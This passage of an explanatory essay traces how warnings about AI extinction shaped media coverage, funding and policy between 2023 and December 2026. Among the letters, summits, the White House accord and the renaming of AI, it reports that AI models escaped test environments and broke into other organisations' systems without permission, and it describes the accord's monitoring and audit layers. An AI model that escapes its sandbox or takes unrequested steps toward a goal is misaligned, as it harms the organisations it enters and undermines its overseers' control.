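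The evidence on media attention mostly goes against the critics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered social risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2 per cent covered existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that news articles focus more on tangible social harms than research papers on AI risk do.

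The critics can point out that environmental harm appeared in 1.9 per cent of the articles, about a quarter of the figure for existential risk. The count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside, and it can't show what editors would have published if nobody had talked about extinction. In a test sample, the language model put about 15 per cent of the harms into an irrelevant category.

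Trippenbach and colleagues studied Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings, while news of suicides linked to chatbots produced much larger jumps in searches for "AI suicide". Extinction seems to have drawn too little public attention in those years to crowd out much else. The subject has become far more prominent since, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before that.

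The critics have stronger evidence for their claims about funding. Over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich backers from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get leading institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This created a group of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. An official who hired mainly from that group would probably hear more about superintelligence than about errors in welfare software, even if nobody intended it.

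Still, the money was a distraction only if donors would otherwise have spent it on work against AI's present harms, and donors who fear extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

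Research papers show little sign that concern about catastrophe is crowding out work on ethics. In Silva's count of conference papers, those on ethics outnumbered those on safety by almost two to one, and hardly any of the safety papers were mainly about catastrophe. The count leaves out most of the research that AI companies don't publish, where priorities may be different.

Some members of the public do weigh the risk of extinction from AI against other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It found that 59 per cent of people agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Over a third of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more, and they mentioned climate change particularly often. This suggests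 that concern about extinction may compete with causes outside AI as much as with the other AI harms that critics have in mind.

The two concerns may even reinforce each other. Someone who learns that companies can't fully control their models has a reason to worry about both hospital software and an AI takeover. The most persuasive script in the Engagious groups began with jobs and harm to children before turning to catastrophe. Participants supported the same regulations whether or not catastrophe worried them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbot suicides will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against much larger dangers. They accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

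Shared measures like these reduce the competition but don't remove it. Suppose a government agency has ten people to test AI models, and next month they only have time to find out either whether a model helps people make biological weapons or whether it rejects qualified job applicants because of their race. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero might well call the weapons test a distraction, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent is unlikely to. Much of the argument about distraction is therefore about how large the risk is, which experiments on readers can't settle.

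## How the stories enter politics and lawmaking

Since 2023, several governments have used words taken from warnings about extinction to explain their decisions about what testing agencies work on. Entman's four parts of a frame (a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy) help show how much of a warning reaches policy. Between the open letters of 2023 and the audit deadlines of December 2026, politicians often repeated the problem the warnings described but seldom adopted the remedy they proposed.

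### 2023: a pause, a sentence and a summit

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that contained all four parts. The problem was that people might lose control of civilisation to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis and colleagues). The cause was a race between AI companies. The moral judgement was that unelected technology leaders had no right to make such a decision for everyone. The proposed remedy was for companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to step in if they refused.

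No leading company stopped, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, wrote to the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many were more worried about how fast the companies were competing, and many had never expected a pause.

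At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was much easier to sign than the March letter, because it named no cause for the risk and no remedy beyond taking it seriously. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who hadn't signed the letter, all signed the statement, which didn't blame them for the danger or ask them to stop anything.

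Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". That is stronger than the sentence they had signed, which compared the risks as priorities without saying they were equally large.

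Fisher and Severini's main criticism is that Guterres presented the statement as the uniform view of experts, when experts disagreed about whether human-level AI would be a disaster or a blessing and, more fundamentally, about whether AI would transform society at all. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known signatories, has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is largely one of temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

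The sentence hid a third disagreement, about the probability of extinction. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many prominent researchers wanted governments to take the risk seriously, but very weak evidence of how big they thought it was.

Politicians had practical reasons to defer to the signatories. They couldn't regulate AI without the cooperation of the people who build it, and few politicians understood the technology well enough to argue. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their AI models. This would help more companies build AI, which was not the remedy proposed in the March letter.

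The largest diplomatic result came in November, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety and fair access. China and the United States both signed. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the text did not mention extinction. They promised research, testing and more meetings. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which now tests whether new models can break into computer networks. The institute is probably the most lasting product of the 2023 warnings, and its work is useful whether or not the extinction story is true.

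While in Britain for the summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, challenged its focus on future harms. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. This stretches the word well beyond Bostrom's definition, but it effectively put present harms on the agenda.

By the 2026 summit in New Delhi, the emphasis on safety had faded. MeriTalk reports that the summit's declaration favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that encourage innovation, a position close to the Trump administration's.

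### October 2025: a call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which did propose a remedy. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably.

The statement also described a much broader problem than the one raised in 2023. It listed economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and risks to national security before extinction. It named AI companies pursuing superintelligence as the cause. Its moral judgement was that nobody should build superintelligence without the public's consent.

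Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, signed again. The other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry and Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Someone who cared mainly about jobs, human dignity or national security could sign without believing that AI would kill anyone. This time, the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, presumably because the proposal would have outlawed what they were trying to build.

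No government has adopted the ban. One difficulty is that a law can't apply directly to superintelligence, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Inspectors would need something they could measure, such as the computing power used in training. But engineers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high the next. Researchers' estimates also vary so widely that it is unclear whose agreement would count as a scientific consensus.

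The idea has nevertheless reached the US Senate. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### September 2026: a resignation and an accord

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. *AI could kill us by decade-end* (New Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed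 it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than people would obey them. He thought the risk from current models was low, so his estimate is a forecast about systems that companies have yet to build. Readers who saw only the headline might think he meant current chatbots.

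Three weeks later the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia went to the White House and signed an accord with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
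2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

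Coxon and the White House responded to the same industry in the same month but described different problems. Coxon saw the race itself as the cause, so better checks inside each company would not remove it. The White House thought the race was good but needed supervision. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to slow down or to stop building AI that improves itself.

### One name for everything

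On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had proposed the change at the United Nations a week earlier. Schwartz (2026) reports in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* that he complained the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" received about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

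In this frame, people underrate a wonderful technology because its name is old-fashioned, and the remedy is a better name. Trump had called anyone who kept using the old term "the enemy". The frame includes no danger, though he did add in December that AI "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful.

The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts or grants. It gives the new term the meaning US law already gives to "artificial intelligence". Giella quotes the definition, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals set by people. Spam filters and software that recommends films both fit this definition.

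Until then, "superintelligence" had usually meant a machine that nobody had built. The government now also uses the word for existing software such as spam filters, so in its vocabulary the sentence "Nobody has built a superintelligence" became false with the order. "Congress should ban superintelligence", once a proposal about future machines, could now mean banning spam filters as well. The claim that "superintelligence could kill everyone" was worth arguing about, but someone who learned the word from a federal website might think it refers to a chatbot for tax questions.

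The last confusion could make the warnings of researchers like Coxon look silly, or it could make ordinary software look frightening. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion article, points out that "superintelligence" already meant abundance to one school of thought in Silicon Valley and doom to another. Only an experiment could show which of these associations, if either, the public will pick up.

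The White House defends the new name by arguing, correctly, that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. But a name for the whole field must also fit its weakest systems. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The damage to the law should be small for now because, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, the legal definition is unchanged. Stanciuc reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Reserving the name for systems far beyond human ability would again distinguish them from other AI, but it would also make most federal uses of the term wrong.

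Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a project using the old term one day after the order. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the usual spelling for the hypothetical kind. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance in its detention facilities.

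The State Department went further than most. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. Yet in December Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement about the AI supply chain, described it as an effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department promised in an announcement to advance Super Intelligence for science and listed 12 projects, six of which had "AI" in their names.

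Some politicians refuse to use the new term, SI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use SI only for a large language model at or near superintelligence. Lieu is trying to keep the older meaning of SI, but people who hear both him and the White House now have to work out which meaning each intends.

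### November and December 2026: who should decide

In November the argument shifted from machines seizing power to people handing it over voluntarily. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if the evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same logic, they argue, if a machine could prevent disasters better than any official, refusing to let it would be irrational, or even wrong.

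Mills collected remarks by Amodei that point in this direction. In February he told the *New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". In 2024 he imagined AI leading research groups and giving orders to humans, and a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

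His rivals framed this as a threat to human agency. They described it as a voluntary surrender, blamed an attitude common among people who work on AI safety, and held that some decisions belong to people no matter how well machines might make them. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, drew on the Book of Genesis, arguing that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". They proposed human control as the remedy, mostly without saying what it would require.

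Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination any more than it justifies autocracy. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it finish a task such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing a program. Axios stood by its report.

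The distinction is a good one, and most of Amodei's quoted remarks are about tasks. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. But an AI that decides what an economy should reward is choosing the goal, not just carrying out a task. Amodei had offered that as one possibility and suggested that the rewards might be derived from human values, so it is unfair to call it his plan. It would still be useful to know whether he now rejects the idea, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

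"Free will" is also a misleading name for what they were arguing about, because philosophers use it for the question of whether people ever really choose what they do. A patient who lets an AI pick her medicine has as much free will as before. But a society could lose the authority to make and reverse decisions, and even a system that governs well can lack legitimate authority.

Amodei also complained that his competitors repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The challenge is fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also building AI that works with less and less supervision, but it applies to Anthropic too. Every party had commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their opening-day price on the day of the exchange.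 Some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash.

Governments were also promising human control of AI. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should be kept "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

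Even in writing, it might not have meant much. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, with 18 seconds for each, is involved in every decision but hardly controls them. The new vocabulary also makes the Voice of America headline ambiguous. A reader can't tell from "military SI" whether the leaders were discussing the targeting software that armies use now, where an agreement would affect soldiers immediately, or a superintelligence that might command armies one day.

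On 3 December, the White House's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord's promises. The task force had formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, but that there is no penalty for missing the date. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

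*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) gives 31 January as the date for minimum standards, so the companies must hire auditors a month before anyone has agreed what the auditors should check against. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditing has the same conflict, but an accountant who approves false accounts can be sued or lose the right to practise. An AI auditor under a voluntary accord has less to fear, unless governments add penalties or companies publish enough of the results for outsiders to check them.

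### What explains the policies

Stories, incidents, company interests and everyday grievances all preceded some of these policies, so timing alone can't show which of them mattered. The content of each policy is a better clue.

The strongest case that the stories influence politics comes from 2023. Few AI systems had done anything alarming by themselves, but world leaders were talking about extinction and holding a summit on safety. ChatGPT would have drawn their attention to AI even without the stories, but it doesn't explain why they discussed catastrophe so much more than, say, cheating in exams. Even then, the stories' influence had limits. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and most of that law deals with uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

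Bareis and colleagues point to Musk's alliance with Trump, and claim that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and the US vice-president, JD Vance, helped bring existential risk into the centre of American policymaking. That part of their argument is unconvincing, because Andreessen and Vance have mostly used their influence to draw attention away from existential risk. Andreessen has ridiculed people who worry about catastrophe, and Vance told the 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

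By September 2026, security incidents at AI companies were a better explanation for the accord. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. Under the first layer of the accord, companies should keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that language to these disclosures. The accord does nothing about the race that Coxon warned of.

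The government had also acted on security before he resigned. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, seeks grant money to develop AI that finds software flaws, expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and gives the Treasury, military and homeland security departments a role in how companies deploy the most advanced models. An official could support all of these steps and still dismiss the idea that AI will cause human extinction.

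When agents escaped from tests and entered other people's networks, the escapes looked like early signs of something worse, because researchers had been predicting for years that capable agents would take unwanted steps to reach their goals. People could otherwise have treated the escapes as ordinary software faults, like a medical scanner that gives the wrong dose. The accord's demand that companies monitor "alignment" as well as security comes from that research. The extinction story, or the argument behind it, seems to have influenced what people thought the hacks meant, while the hacks made the issue urgent.

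Company interests explain why the remedy was a voluntary accord better than they explain why there was a remedy at all. Firms that have just suffered embarrassing failures might welcome such an accord, since it reassures customers and may delay laws. Trump also opposed new rules, so the result suited both sides. But interests differ within an AI company. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of senior researchers who challenge their own executives and complicate negotiations with Washington. The companies need these researchers to build better models, so any deal has to be acceptable to the researchers too. Some of what looks like company policy may therefore come from employees who sincerely fear what they are building.

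Concerns about jobs and electricity bills led to a different set of policies. BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge* reports that seven technology companies promised to cover the energy needs of their data centres without passing the costs on to consumers. That pledge was not binding either, and Trump remarked that data centres "need some PR help". Voters went further, deciding against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Opponents complained about bills, water and air pollution. If these votes make it much harder to build data centres, they could slow AI development more than the accord does, although they don't feature in either the extinction story or the Singularity story.

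### Who gains from talk of doom

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the whole discussion starts from an illusion. He thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence rests on three errors. The first is to treat intelligence as a single general quality that a machine could keep gaining. The second is to believe that machines have their own goals and a will to survive, when people set their goals. The third is to assume that a very intelligent machine would have almost unlimited physical power. He would rather regulate particular uses of AI, leaving medical AI to medical regulators and copying to copyright law.

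His third point usefully corrects stories in which a clever enough program can do anything, and it fits what Richards and colleagues say about AI's dependence on people. His second is harder to maintain after the incidents of 2026, in which agents used means nobody had asked for to pursue a goal people had set. Regulating one use at a time also becomes difficult when the same model writes software, answers medical questions and breaks into networks, because a medical regulator would see only part of what it could do. Still, much of Mueller's advice holds up even if he is wrong about AGI, since hospitals need rules for medical AI regardless. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios also prefers sector-by-sector regulation.

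Other critics say that talk of doom serves the companies that build AI, but they disagree about how. Andreessen, as quoted by Fisher and Severini, accuses some chief executives of wanting rules that create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Bareis and colleagues, drawing on other critics, argue that alarming claims about AI's power bring its promoters attention, political influence and investment. In this second account, companies can benefit from the claims without any new regulation.

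Some evidence supports Andreessen's version. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and a licence is easier for a large company to get than for a small one. The following year, California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. In the form Bareis and colleagues describe, it would have required safety testing, created an oversight board and made large companies legally liable. The Center for AI Safety supported the bill, but OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies' opposition counts against the claim that they talked about doom to get burdensome rules. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the debate, because his firm invests in the start-ups that he says the rules would hurt.

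A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law burdens established firms more than most of their smaller rivals, the opposite of what the cartel theory predicts.

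The version about attention and investment is harder to refute. In the prospectus for its sale of shares, which Basu describes, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. The warning evidently did not deter everyone. However, companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and leaving one out could expose them to lawsuits, so Anthropic would probably have included the warning whether or not it helped sales. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as advertising, since he left the industry and accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

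A company can benefit from a belief that is true, and its executives can sincerely hold that belief. Their financial motive is a reason to check their claims against evidence from people who don't work for them, such as government testers and academic researchers, but it doesn't prove that the claims are false. The same is true of companies that benefit from calling the danger exaggerated.

Critics can fairly ask whether rules that come out of the extinction story help people whom AI is harming now. Some do. Requiring a company to keep its AI agents from hacking protects the organisations they would have broken into, and stopping models from helping with biological weapons protects people today as well as in 2030. An outside auditor might also find faults unrelated to catastrophe. But the accord's four layers, as Mascellino sets them out, have no specific requirement about biased hiring software,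 lost jobs or chatbots that encourage suicide. To prevent those harms, governments would have to write separate rules or enforce existing laws, such as those against discrimination.
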